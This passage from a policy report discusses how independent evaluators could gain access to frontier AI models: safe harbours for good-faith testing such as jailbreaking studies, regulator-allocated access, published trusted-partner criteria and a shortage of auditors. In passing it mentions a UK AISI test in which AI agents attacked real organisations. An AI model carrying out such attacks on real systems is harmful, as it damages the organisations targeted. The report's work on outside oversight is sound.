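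The government has done less. On 5 October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the new federal task force a role in enforcing the accord. Later that month, the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, said its first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes him but does not explain what the protocol requires. The task force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

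The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and set standards. Shared standards would save evaluators from renegotiating every term, but Crowell & Moring warn that meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### A safe harbour for good-faith research

All the arrangements described so far would suit an organisation such as METR better than a lone academic. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test released models without the developer's invitation. The developer would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for good-faith research.

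A researcher needs both promises, because a company that only promised not to sue could still stop a jailbreaking study by closing the researcher's account. To prevent criminals from claiming the same protection, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance. Developers could also investigate suspensions and let researchers appeal.

With a safe harbour, researchers decide for themselves whether to take part, and they can publish what they like after giving the company time to fix dangerous flaws. The company gives them no new access, so the model's weights are no more exposed than before. It mostly needs staff time to check claims and handle appeals. More people can do outside testing, since they don't need a contract or a secure office. However, a company's promise of safe harbour does not bind prosecutors or other companies,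 and it does not give anyone a helpful-only model or earlier access.

Under the EU code's version of this idea, signatories should give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with few safeguards, and should not retaliate against them for good-faith testing or publication. Brundage and colleagues also want targeted safe harbours, but only for testers who follow established best practice. They worry about a "liability gap", in which nobody pays for the damage when a protected test goes wrong. UK AISI's July test, in which agents attacked real organisations, shows why it is sensible to require best practice.

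### Letting someone else allocate access

In a study for Mozilla, Harrington and Vermeulen proposed that an independent body should decide which researchers get access. The body would publish its criteria, assess proposals and explain its refusals. A developer could then no longer turn down a critic by ignoring their application. The developer would still run the model on its own servers, so it would not have to give anyone a copy.

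The proposal determines who chooses the tester, but everything else needs further rules. For example, a developer could accept the sociologist the body chose but give her only four days with a heavily filtered model. The body would also need enough technical knowledge to tell a serious biosecurity study from a dangerous one, and might have to hire experts who could otherwise be doing the tests.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets up a somewhat similar system, though it gives vetted researchers access to data rather than AI models. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work, discloses the funding, needs the data to study risks to society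 in the EU and can keep it secure. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

In principle, this is much better for academics than early access. The company does not choose the researcher, and it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses to comply.

But researchers could not apply for internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, three years after the EU adopted the act. Many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator must handle a large share of the applications. A platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it believes that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator then has 15 more to decide. These two steps alone could use up the two or three weeks that OpenAI's best-treated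 testers had before a launch. Applicants must also belong to a research organisation, which excludes many journalists and independent researchers.

Companies may also resist. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its public data. A simpler rule in the same article covers that kind of access. The fine shows that the law has some force, but a researcher who waited for it would have missed what she wanted to study.

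For AI models, a regulator could approve researchers before there was a model to test, so that a suitable group could start the same week a developer had a launch candidate ready. The regulator would need to repeat the security checks from time to time, and approved researchers would have to be free at short notice, which is difficult for people who teach.

### Published criteria for trusted partners

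Under Executive Order 14409, "trusted partners", mainly companies that run critical infrastructure, may receive models early, but there are no public criteria for choosing them. In a narrower proposal, the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency.

Published criteria would let a small water company see whether it qualified and complain if a larger rival got access on weaker grounds. NIST could write them cheaply and without revealing secrets about a model. But they would do little for academics, because the partners receive models to protect their own systems rather than to publish research. The developer would also still decide whether to take part.

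The federation also suggests having federally funded research and development centres check the NSA's classification of models. These are private non-profit or university-run organisations that work mostly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and qualified staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

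This would add time and expense, which the federation considers manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. It would address commercial conflicts of interest well, but political pressure less well, since the same department would appoint and pay the centres.

### Too few people to do the work

METR has to divide its staff between Anthropic and OpenAI while also investigating incidents at both. Its capacity was already a problem in the spring, when it did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly despite having early access. If each of the accord's six signatories hosted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need 36 people in total. Separate teams for hacking, biology and loss of control at each company would need 108. The EU code and the Illinois law will add to the demand for evaluators.

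The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had few people to examine a huge amount of evidence. According to Mother Jones, three researchers had two days on site at first, and six in total. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Better software may eventually make up for some of the shortage of people, but an auditor who relies on AI agents to read the transcripts has to check the agents too.

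More money will bring in more evaluators, though not necessarily independent ones. Accenture can hire quickly because it has other business, including business with Anthropic. Non-profits that refuse payment avoid that conflict of interest but have to find donors. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine. This is reasonable, but it rules out many former employees who know how the company's systems work, unless they sell their shares.

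Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors, with specialist certificates, so that a small biosecurity group could examine one part of a company without understanding all of it. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Crowell & Moring report that in October 2026 California adopted laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. An accreditation system takes time to build, and Illinois has allowed until 2028 for training auditors and deciding what counts as a competent audit. If accreditation copies the habits of large accounting firms, it could also shut out the small research groups that currently do much of the best work.
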